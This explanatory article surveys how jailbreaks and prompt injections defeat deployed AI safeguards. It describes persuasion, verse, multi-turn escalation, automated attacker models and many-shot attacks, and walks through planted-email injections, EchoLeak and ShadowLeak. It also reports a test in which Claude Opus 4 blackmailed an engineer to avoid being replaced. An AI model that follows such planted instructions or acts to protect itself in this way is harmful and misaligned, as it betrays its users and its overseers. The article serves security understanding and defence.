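# How attackers get past the safety controls of deployed AI systems, and what public demonstrations of it show

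## What are an AI system's safety controls, and what counts as getting past them?

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards to try to stop people from using the models to cause harm, for example to build weapons, write malware or commit fraud. The first safeguard is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. The company then adds filters, monitoring and controls on customers' accounts.

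People get past safeguards mainly in two ways. In a jailbreak, the model's own user writes prompts that get it to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or of the operator, the business that runs the product. Security researchers, hobbyists and AI companies look for both kinds of attack and often publish what they find.

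### One stream of text

Both attacks depend on how a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, processes text. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes which tokens are likely to follow the sequence so far, adds one, and repeats this with the longer sequence until the answer is complete.

The user's message is only part of that sequence. The operator usually puts a system prompt before it, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of a few lines telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. If the product looks things up, its software adds the documents or web pages it has found. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by browsing, sending email or running code.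 It also adds the result of each action to the sequence before the model chooses the next one.

A person reading all this would separate the parts by who wrote them. The model has no separate channel for each part, and NIST traces many of these systems' security weaknesses to that. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further and says that inside a model there is only a next token to predict, with no data or instructions. In his example, the developer of a recruiting tool writes an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the software pastes each candidate's CV below it. The recruiter sees the first as an order and the second as the thing to judge, but to the model both are text that affects what comes next.

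Developers try to restore the distinction by labeling the parts of the sequence, and some also train their models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user's words and both above anything in a retrieved document. These measures make a model more likely to follow the right instructions but do not guarantee it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models still cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from.

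### How a model learns to refuse

A model also learns to refuse requests through training, and NIST describes the usual stages using OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. In pre-training, the model practises predicting the next token across an enormous quantity of raw internet text. It picks up language and facts, along with much that its developer would rather it did not pass on. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it trains on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of ideal responses. The ideal response to a harmful request in that set is a refusal.

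The last stages of training use rewards instead of examples. People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which are better. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score new answers. The main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the graders preferred a polite refusal over bomb-making instructions, refusals score well on similar prompts and the model produces more of them.

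After training, a model is likely to produce a refusal when the text so far resembles the harmful requests it was trained on, but no one writes a rule for which requests to stop. The likelihood of a refusal depends on the wording and on everything else in the sequence. The same request can also be refused on one try and answered on the next, because most products choose among the likely tokens partly at random. Bank software that blocks transfers above a set limit, by contrast, applies the same test every time.

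Safety training also does not remove what the model learned earlier. NIST describes attackers as trying to recover capabilities that a developer has curbed, which presupposes that the model still has them. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data beforehand, or try to make the model "unlearn" it afterwards. But filtering may weaken the model's general abilities and its ability to recognise harmful content, and researchers have extracted supposedly unlearned knowledge. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, a user can remove the refusals with some further training.

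### The layers around the model

A learned tendency will sometimes fail, so developers add protections outside the model. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring alongside safety training for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks text and blocks what it flags as dangerous. Input classifiers check the user's request, while output classifiers check the model's answer, in some systems as the model produces it, and can cut it off partway. Companies also monitor past conversations for misuse that got through, which is why Anthropic began to keep customers' Fable data for 30 days. Account controls let a company act against individual users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, allows it to warn users, slow or limit their use, or suspend or end their access. Some companies also check who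 a customer is before granting access to riskier capabilities. Agents need limits on their actions too. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), the company's agent asks the user to confirm before it completes a purchase, and its tools run code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the code can do little damage.

Getting past one layer therefore doesn't mean getting past all the safeguards. A user may find wording that the model would answer, but the output classifier may block the answer. Even a user who gets the answer may lose the account the next day. Security engineers call this use of several layers defence in depth. It works best when the layers fail on different inputs, and NIST warns that a classifier may miss the same inputs as the model it guards. Classifiers also block some harmless requests, which are called false positives, so a company that makes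 its classifiers stricter annoys more customers.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

The two attacks differ in who carries them out, who is harmed and whose instructions are overridden. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and overrides the developer's instructions, or the operator's where the system prompt sets the rule. The user gets what he asked for. Any harm falls on outsiders, such as malware victims, or on a user who has chosen to run the risk. Willison (2026) classes as jailbreaking a case reported by the journalist Ashlee Vance, in which a hobbyist wanted to build a nuclear fusor, a small device that fuses atoms. The hobbyist eventually wore down Claude's resistance, apparently by convincing it that he knew what he was doing. Claude then began to give him detailed guidance, including on how to survive the project.

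In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who may never have used the AI system. With the recruiters' tool, for example, a candidate could add text to his CV that is invisible to human readers and tells the model to approve him for interview. If the model complies, it follows the candidate's instructions over the recruiter's, and the recruiter gets a bad shortlist with no sign that anything went wrong. NIST observes that the victim of such an attack is in many cases the system's own user. OpenAI compares prompt injection to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into handing over passwords.

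The CV case also shows why a model that refuses every harmful request could still follow an injected instruction. Approving candidates is what the tool is for, so the request is forbidden only because of who wrote it, and a model that receives all its text in one stream is poorly placed to check that. Injection and jailbreaking methods can still overlap, since an attacker who plants text in a document may phrase it with the same tricks that jailbreakers use.

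Sources differ on how to separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. NIST and *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, both call prompt injection "direct" when the user types the malicious text and "indirect" when it arrives through outside material. NIST's 2024 edition classed jailbreaking as direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. He argues that developers who take prompt injection to mean tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing conclude that it is the model maker's problem, and then build products in which a stranger can direct the software by sending an email that it reads. He seems right about this, and the narrower definition, in which prompt injection always involves instructions planted in what the model reads, keeps the two victims distinct.

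### Where the terms came from

Jailbreaking is the older word. From 2007, iPhone owners used it for removing Apple's restrictions on which software a phone would run. By March 2023, the press was also using it for tricking ChatGPT into misbehaving, another way for users to free a product from its maker's limits.

Prompt injection dates from 2022. Willison (2022) proposed the name on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside showed that text submitted for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 model drop the translation and do something else. Willison later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with using the phrase on 13 May. The first public victim was a recruitment startup, which released a Twitter bot on 15 September that replied to any post about remote work. Members of the public were soon getting the bot to write whatever they liked.

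The name "prompt injection" refers to SQL injection, a much older attack on websites that use SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written site builds its command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way these models work. In December 2025 David C called the comparison dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix that may never come.

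### How broad an attack is, and how often it works

A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed its new protections at universal jailbreaks that could draw out long chains of information useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did not aim to stop narrow jailbreaks in that area, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. The reasoning is that a weapons project has many steps, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step gains much less than one who can reuse the same jailbreak throughout.

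How many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal is a matter of convention. In a trial that Anthropic reported in February 2025, a jailbreak counted only if it got the model to answer all ten questions on a forbidden list in detail. Willison thought this too strict, since a method that worked on only some of the ten would still have exposed a worrying gap. It is better to treat universality as a scale, as Anthropic now does by considering how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack a single technique works on. NIST uses a separate term, "transferable", for an attack that also works on models other than the one it was found on.

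Much of what the public knows about these weaknesses comes from red teaming, which means attacking a system to find where it fails, either with its owner's consent or in the public interest. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours testing that model's safeguards before its launch. A test that finds no weaknesses shows only that one group of testers found none at one time. NIST cautions that such exercises may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find.

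Testers often report an attack success rate, which means little unless readers know whether it is a share of attempts or of requests. Suppose testers try an attack ten times on each of 100 harmful requests, and it works exactly once on each. The attack succeeded on 10% of attempts but 100% of requests. The difference matters because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time then has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not fully independent and a company may close the account long before the hundredth.

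An attack's success rate also depends on which layers of protection were switched on. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against prompt injection while the model operated a computer, it reported that 71% of attacks were prevented without additional safeguards and 89% with them. Attacks therefore succeeded 29% of the time against the model alone and 11% of the time against the protected system. Willison considered even the 89% prevention rate very poor, because stopping 99% of attacks counts as failure in ordinary application security.

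### What falls outside

Whether something counts as getting past the safeguards depends on what they were meant to prevent. Anthropic does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, and it publishes those prompts, but NIST lists extracting a system prompt as an attack because some operators treat theirs as a trade secret. Public claims of a jailbreak can fail for the same reason. A hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported the company's reply that it was not a real jailbreak.

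A model that misbehaves with no attacker involved is a different problem. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that tries to carry out a harmless request in a way the user never intended. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail the engineer, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values. The testers designed the scenario to see what the model would do, but nobody told it, openly or covertly, to blackmail anyone. Limits on what an agent can access contain the damage whether or not there is an attacker, but training a model to resist manipulation does not address misbehaviour that occurs without it.

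Theft of a model is a conventional computer security problem. A thief who copies the parameters can run the model without the company's classifiers, monitoring or account rules. Anthropic therefore keeps its protections against theft separate from those against misuse. One protection against theft limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the parameters, so that copying such large files would take long enough for someone to notice.

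Ordinary errors do not count either. A chatbot that invents a court case or misreads a spreadsheet may do harm, but no one has gotten past a safety control.

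## How do jailbreaks get a model to do what it was trained to refuse?

A jailbreak changes the text a model receives to make a refusal less likely, while the user still wants the same harmful answer. People have published many jailbreaks, often under names such as Crescendo, Deceptive Delight and Echo Chamber. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Star, calls these names grandiose.

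The names give little idea of why an attack works, so sorting attacks by the weakness they rely on is more useful. A model may accept a false account of the situation, respond to social pressure, miss the harm in a request written in an unusual form, or go along with a conversation that gradually turns harmful. Automated search can find gaps in its refusals that a person would be unlikely to notice, and a very long input can outweigh its training to refuse.

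### False context

Whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking and why. A security tester with the owner's permission and a criminal without it may need the same help to break into a network. The model has only the user's explanation and usually cannot check it. If it gives that explanation too much weight, an attacker can get its help by lying.

The first well-known jailbreaks gave the model a role to play. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was a family of prompts that users shared in the months after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., 2025) explains that a fictional setting makes it unclear whether the model's usual rules apply. It adds that models have since become harder to fool, so newer jailbreaks tend to need long conversations, automated search or carefully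 built prompts.

Pretence still works on some recent models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for the networking company Cisco. Impersonation was among the three kinds of manipulation that most often got past the models in a single prompt.

Claims of permission are harder to deal with than fiction because they are often true. In April 2026, researchers at the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences. They told Anthropic, but The Star reports that the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might hinder companies that use Claude to protect their own networks, as well as criminals. A team at the University of Technology Sydney instead presented its request as a simulation, and a commercial model produced a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party,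 with images and posts tailored to each platform.

Attackers' prompt logs, reported in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026), show that criminals also make false claims of this kind. Checking customers' identities partly avoids the problem, because the company then doesn't have to rely only on what customers type.

### Social persuasion

Some jailbreaks use only ordinary persuasion. A model learns from human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours and make allowances for their own group. A prompt that appeals to one of these tendencies can shift the model's answers in the same way, even if the appeal has no bearing on whether the request is safe.

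Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have twice measured how persuasion affects a model's compliance. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before it answers, with a mild request to insult the user. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied about a third of the time with ordinary prompts and 72% of the time with persuasive ones.

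The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested a more serious request, for instructions on making a regulated drug or drug ingredient. The researchers used three models that do reason before answering, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They took seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the co-authors. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They tested six substances and ran every combination of model, principle, prompt version and substance 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

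Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment, in which the user first gets the model to agree to a milder request, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Appeals to a shared identity raised it from 23% to 45%. Flattery raised compliance only from 19% to 26%, and the models sometimes identified the flattery in their written reasoning.

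The finding that persuasion matters is solid because the experiment used a matched control for every prompt and many repetitions. How dangerous this makes the models is less clear. The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the results describe borderline requests. An AI judge rated how specific the answers were, not whether the chemistry would work.

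The researchers point out that the experiment also does not rank the principles, because each result depends on how they worded the prompts. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, so the setting of the question mattered at least as much as any principle did. The published rates imply that persuasion raised the odds of compliance by a factor of about 1.9, though Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, wrote that it more than doubled them. The compliance rate itself rose by less than half.

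The increase was almost 40 percentage points in 2025 and 16 in 2026. Meincke and colleagues think reasoning models are more resistant, but the second study also used a harder request, so it is unclear from the comparison how much of the difference comes from better models. Meincke told the magazine he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

### Unusual form

Some jailbreaks put a request in a form that the model's safety training hardly covered. The model can often still interpret the request, but the form does not trigger the refusal that plain wording would have. Early attacks of this kind used less common languages, ciphers or altered spelling. A study that used requests written in verse brought the weakness to wide attention.

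Bisconti and colleagues, most of them at Icaro Lab in Italy, ran two experiments. In the first, they wrote 20 poems in English and Italian. Each poem expressed a harmful request through metaphor and ended with an instruction. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies, and got unsafe answers in 62% of attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to every poem, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

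The second experiment is better evidence about the effect of verse, because it tested the same requests in prose and in verse. The researchers took 1,200 harmful requests from a public safety test by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and had an AI model rewrite each one as a poem. The share of requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse, with very large differences between companies.

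| Company | Unsafe answers, prose | Unsafe answers, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% |

The paper's title overstates the method's reach by calling it universal, since Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers in verse than in prose (0.6% against 2.3%). Smaller models also often resisted better than larger ones from the same company. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 10% of the hand-written poems, GPT-5 mini to 5% and GPT-5 nano to none. The researchers suggest that a small model may not understand the request in the poem. If so, some of its apparent safety comes from a lack of ability, and a more capable successor could lose it.

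The 43% may also include answers that would not help a criminal, because an answer could count as unsafe merely for going along with a harmful request. The three AI judges that marked the answers were themselves among the models under test, although people checked a sample of 600 answers and largely agreed with them. Bisconti and colleagues say they judged conservatively, so their rates are likely a lower bound. That seems doubtful, since they also acknowledge that AI judges tend to overcount harmful answers. The gap between prose and verse is more trustworthy than either figure alone because the same judges marked both.

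Press reports disagree about how many models the researchers tested. The Star says they used poetic language to trick 31 systems, while Farrant (2025), in *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows*, gives 25. The paper names 25. The figure of 31 probably comes from a later study at the same laboratory. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on five unusual styles of prose.

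That later study shows that the weakness persisted in models on sale in early 2026. Plain requests drew unsafe answers 4% of the time, and restyled ones 55%. The rates for restyled requests ranged from 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 failed on 30% of them, whereas the older GPT-5 had failed on only 6% of the requests in verse. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that a model that resists one odd style may still fail on another.

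The 2026 figures may be too high, because the researchers told their AI judges to mark doubtful answers as unsafe. The rewritten requests also disguised their purpose, so the test does not isolate the effect of style as well as the poetry experiment did. Requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had the highest failure rate across all 31 models, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to the rewritten requests in that category.

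Ciphers and other encodings get less attention than striking methods like poetry. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn that widely publicised attacks dominate safety tests and that encoded requests may be underrepresented. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist encoded requests.

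### Gradual escalation

A user can also spread a harmful request over a conversation, either by starting with harmless questions and moving towards it in small steps or by dividing the task into parts that each look innocent. Each message may then look too harmless to trigger a refusal. The model's earlier answers are also part of the text it continues, so after several helpful answers it becomes more likely to give another.

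Conley and Chang compared one-message attacks with attacks in conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. They sent each of 15 models 2,006 single prompts and also ran 6,986 attacks in conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2% of the single prompts and 11% of the attacks in conversations. The failure rate rose from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4 and from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro.

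The pattern varied by model. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversation than on single prompts, one of them by 35 percentage points. For xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the conversational rate was 45 points lower with reasoning mode switched on. For all 15 models, a score on single prompts is a poor guide to how the model will hold up against a persistent user.

These rates are shares of attacks, and conversations averaged almost five attacks each, so the share of conversations in which at least one attack worked is probably higher. But Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product, which might have stopped some of the answers.

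Two months later, Cisco researchers tried gradual escalation on biological weapons, one of the subjects that AI companies guard most closely. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that they got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about these weapons within five turns (a turn is one message and its reply) by steering the conversation little by little around the models' restrictions. Vivek (2026), in *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, also attributes the result to persistence.

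The headline of Constantin's article also gives attack success rates as high as 88%. That number matches the worst conversational result in Cisco's May report and appears to come from there. The report covered many kinds of harm, so 88% is probably not the success rate for questions about biological weapons.

The seriousness of the July result depends on what the chatbots disclosed. "Information about biological weapons" could mean textbook history or practical help with a dangerous step. An attacker could get single facts in five turns without getting the long chains of information that Anthropic's strongest protections are meant to stop. Stricter limits would also hinder legitimate research. The same article reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

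### Automated search

Since refusal is only a learned tendency, it is likely to be weak on some inputs, including some that no person would think of. A computer can search for these inputs by trying many variations and keeping the ones that bring the model closer to complying.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the parameters of open-weight models to search for strings of characters that made a refusal less likely when added to a request. Some of the strings also worked on closed models. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver point out that these strings are usually meaningless to a human reader. A filter that flags improbable text can therefore catch them easily.

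Other researchers had language models write the attacks, which produced fluent text that such a filter would miss. Those systems generally needed specially trained attacker models or elaborate instructions. Hagendorff and colleagues, writing in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, asked whether an ordinary reasoning model could write the attacks without either.

Researchers used four models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received general instructions and a harmful request to pursue, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models without human intervention. The researchers repeated this for 70 requests in seven subject areas, and AI judges scored each answer for harm on a scale that went up to 5.

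The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got at least one target to give an answer with the top harm score. Each request had 36 chances to count as a success, one for each pairing of attacker and target. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, later updated to 2026) repeats the figure without this explanation.

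Results varied widely between target models. Across all four attackers combined, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86% (two of 70). The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, largely because it kept revealing its tactics to the target and sometimes lost track of whether it was the attacker or the target.

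Two control experiments support the claim that the attackers got the targets to comply. When the researchers put the 70 requests to the targets directly, even the weakest target gave a top-scoring answer to only three. The researchers also used DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, as the attacker on a random subset of the requests, and only four of 900 answers got the top score.

Hagendorff and colleagues call the result an "alignment regression", meaning that as models get better at reasoning, they also get better at breaking down the safety training of other models. Their evidence fits that idea but does not show that the trend is inevitable. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, was a poor attacker, and Claude 4 Sonnet resisted nearly all of the attacks. Most of the persuasive tactics the attacking models used were already in their instructions.

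The researchers also tried a simple defence. They added a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had been escalating towards harm. When DeepSeek-R1 then attacked using ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages drew a top-scoring answer. The researchers did not establish how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt.

The method matters mainly because an attacker would need access to one capable model instead of a team of specialists. The models it targeted are now from earlier generations, but other work supports the same conclusion. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes "investigator agents", which developers train by rewarding them whenever they draw out a chosen behaviour. Some with only about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, have jailbroken much larger models.

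### Very long inputs

A language model picks up patterns from its prompt as well as from its training, so a few examples in a prompt can teach it a new format. In the same way, a very long prompt with enough examples of unwanted behaviour can lead it to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Anthropic described this attack, called many-shot jailbreaking, in April 2024 and found that it worked better as the number of examples grew. Early chatbots could take in only a few pages at a time, so the attack became practical only when companies built models that could read whole books.

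Long, complicated inputs may also draw a model's processing away from the harmful part. Galisai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the later stages of training include too few long texts. In the *Nature Communications* experiment, the attackers surrounded their requests with dense technical jargon in 44% of cases. Those messages averaged 532 tokens, and the longest was 8,001. The researchers connect this to earlier findings that excessive complexity can defeat safety filters, but they did not test length separately from the other tactics in the same conversations. There is less evidence about 2026 models for this tactic than for verse or gradual escalation.

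### Why jailbreaks are hard to sort

Many real attacks exploit several of these weaknesses at once. The commitment principle in the Wharton study starts with a milder request, so it is also a short form of gradual escalation. A poem is an unusual form, but it can also work like fiction. The AI attackers in the *Nature Communications* study used flattery or rapport in 85% of cases and an educational or research pretext in 69%, so they often combined persuasion with false context.

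Maple and colleagues, who drew up a classification of jailbreaks for MLCommons, found that existing classifications have overlapping categories and mix broad types with specific tricks. This makes progress hard to measure, because two testers may put the same prompt in different categories. Their results for "role play", for example, would then not be comparable, and a company that claims to have fixed a type of attack may have fixed only a few familiar examples of it.

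Their solution is to use fixed rules to put each prompt in exactly one category, based on how it manipulates the model, regardless of the harm it aims at. Testers can then draw a balanced sample from all the categories and report a separate result for each. They also run each request in its original form first, to see what the manipulation added.

The rules work only because the classification is narrow. It covers only attacks that fit in a single prompt and don't depend mainly on social engineering, which excludes Cisco's five-turn test and much of what the Wharton researchers studied. Maple and colleagues plan to extend it beyond single prompts. Until they do, a test built on it could miss a weakness like that of GPT-5.4, which let through very few of Cisco's single-prompt attacks but a quarter of those carried out over a conversation.

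## How does prompt injection turn an AI agent against its own user?

A user gives an AI agent permission to read her files and act for her. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits that permission by putting text where the agent will read it.

### A planted email

Suppose Maria runs the office of a small building firm. Her AI assistant can search her mailbox, read messages and send replies. A stranger emails her what looks like a supplier's newsletter. The email also contains instructions for the assistant to find recent invoices and send copies to an outside address. The stranger has formatted these instructions so that Maria won't see them.

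Maria asks the assistant to summarise her new messages. Its software fetches them and adds them to the model's input, after the system prompt and her request. The most likely continuation would normally be the start of a summary. But developers train agents to act on requests, and this input now contains a request for a search, so a command to search the mailbox is also likely. If the model produces that command, the software runs it and adds the invoices to the input. The model may then send them, following the instructions in the passage. Afterwards it writes the summary, and Maria reads that a supplier has a new catalogue and two clients want to move their appointments.

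The stranger now knows who the firm's clients are and how much they owe, so he can send them convincing requests to pay into a different account. He got this information without needing Maria's password, and the mail server's records show only her assistant searching and sending email, as it does every day.

Like the passage hidden in the CV, the stranger's passage asks for a normal office task. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an injection needs no jailbreak. The attack can still fail, since the model may carry on with the summary or warn Maria about the odd passage. But the stranger can send the same email to a thousand people, a danger that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes, and he profits even if only a few of their assistants comply.

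### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Maria's assistant went wrong much as a database does under SQL injection, but the remedy for SQL injection does not work on a language model. It relies on the database keeping commands separate from a visitor's input, and a language model has no such separation to enforce. David C argues that labels, training and attempts to detect suspicious passages all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

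David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an older computer security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. For Maria, this means asking whether she would let a stranger search her mailbox and send email from her account.

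Brodt and colleagues add that the damage from SQL injection is mostly confined to the database, while a prompt injection can affect anything the AI product has permission to do. They also note that SQL injection has the same effect each time but prompt injection is unpredictable, so a developer learns little from seeing a prompt injection fail once.

### The three conditions for data theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. Maria's assistant meets all three.

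Removing any one of these three abilities would probably have prevented the theft. An assistant that couldn't search old messages would have had no invoices to send. One that read only messages from Maria's colleagues would probably not have received the stranger's passage, though a colleague might have forwarded it. One that couldn't contact the outside world might have collected the invoices but couldn't have sent them to the stranger.

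All three conditions are hard to remove. Strangers can put text into emails, shared documents, calendar invitations, web pages and customer forms, so almost any useful source of information is partly untrusted. Data can also leave by routes that don't look like sending. For example, when an assistant opens a web page, its request goes to someone else's server and can carry information. Customers also pay for all three conditions, because they want an assistant that knows their business, reads what other people send and can reply.

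The list covers only theft. An agent with no way to send data out could still follow an injected instruction to delete files, place an order or leave something out of a summary. Brodt and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to operate devices in a home. They consider the most serious case to be agents that can run code, because an attacker who controls one can install ordinary malware and no longer needs the AI.

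### EchoLeak

In 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, met all three conditions. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outsider's email could get into the text Copilot was working from, and Copilot would follow instructions in it. Copilot could also read the organisation's internal material and had a way to send requests outside the organisation. In a controlled test, Copilot collected data from beyond the malicious email and put it into a request that the attacker could observe.

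The employee didn't have to click on anything, so training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have helped. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and reported no known use of it against customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, where "real-world" means only that the attack worked on a commercial product.

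Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. A planted email could make the tool search for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. The tool ran on OpenAI's computers, so the data could leave without passing through the user's browser or the employer's network, where security staff might have noticed it. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of an attack on the public.

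Fixing one route does not fix the general weakness. By January 2026, Brodt and colleagues had recorded broadly similar data leaks in business assistants from Salesforce, Google and Notion. These leaks also came from researchers' tests, but they show that EchoLeak was not a mistake unique to Microsoft.

### From one bad answer to a chain of steps

Brodt and colleagues think "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name for these attacks. They propose "promptware", meaning prompts that behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages, a sequence security analysts call a kill chain. This division helps defenders because they can sometimes stop an attack at a later stage after failing to prevent an earlier one.

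The stages are as follows.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for data and tools that the attack could use |
| Persistence | The instructions remain available for later sessions, for example in a mailbox or the assistant's long-term memory |
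| Command and control | The attacker sends the compromised assistant new instructions |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other programs, agents or people |
| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves his aim, such as stealing data or money |

An attack can skip stages. The stranger who wrote to Maria needed no jailbreak and no way to send further instructions.

The study covers 36 pieces of research and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 of the attacks went through four or more stages. The study's introduction gives at least 15, but its case-by-case table supports the higher figure. Most of the 21 cases from 2025 and January 2026 reached four stages, but none of the three from 2023 did.

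The additional stages match features that companies were adding to their products. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) that passed from one AI email assistant to another in the messages they sent. That October, another demonstration used ChatGPT's memory feature to make ChatGPT keep checking for new instructions from an attacker. AI coding assistants account for seven of the 21 most recent cases. They are attractive targets because they can run code and often have access to passwords and keys.

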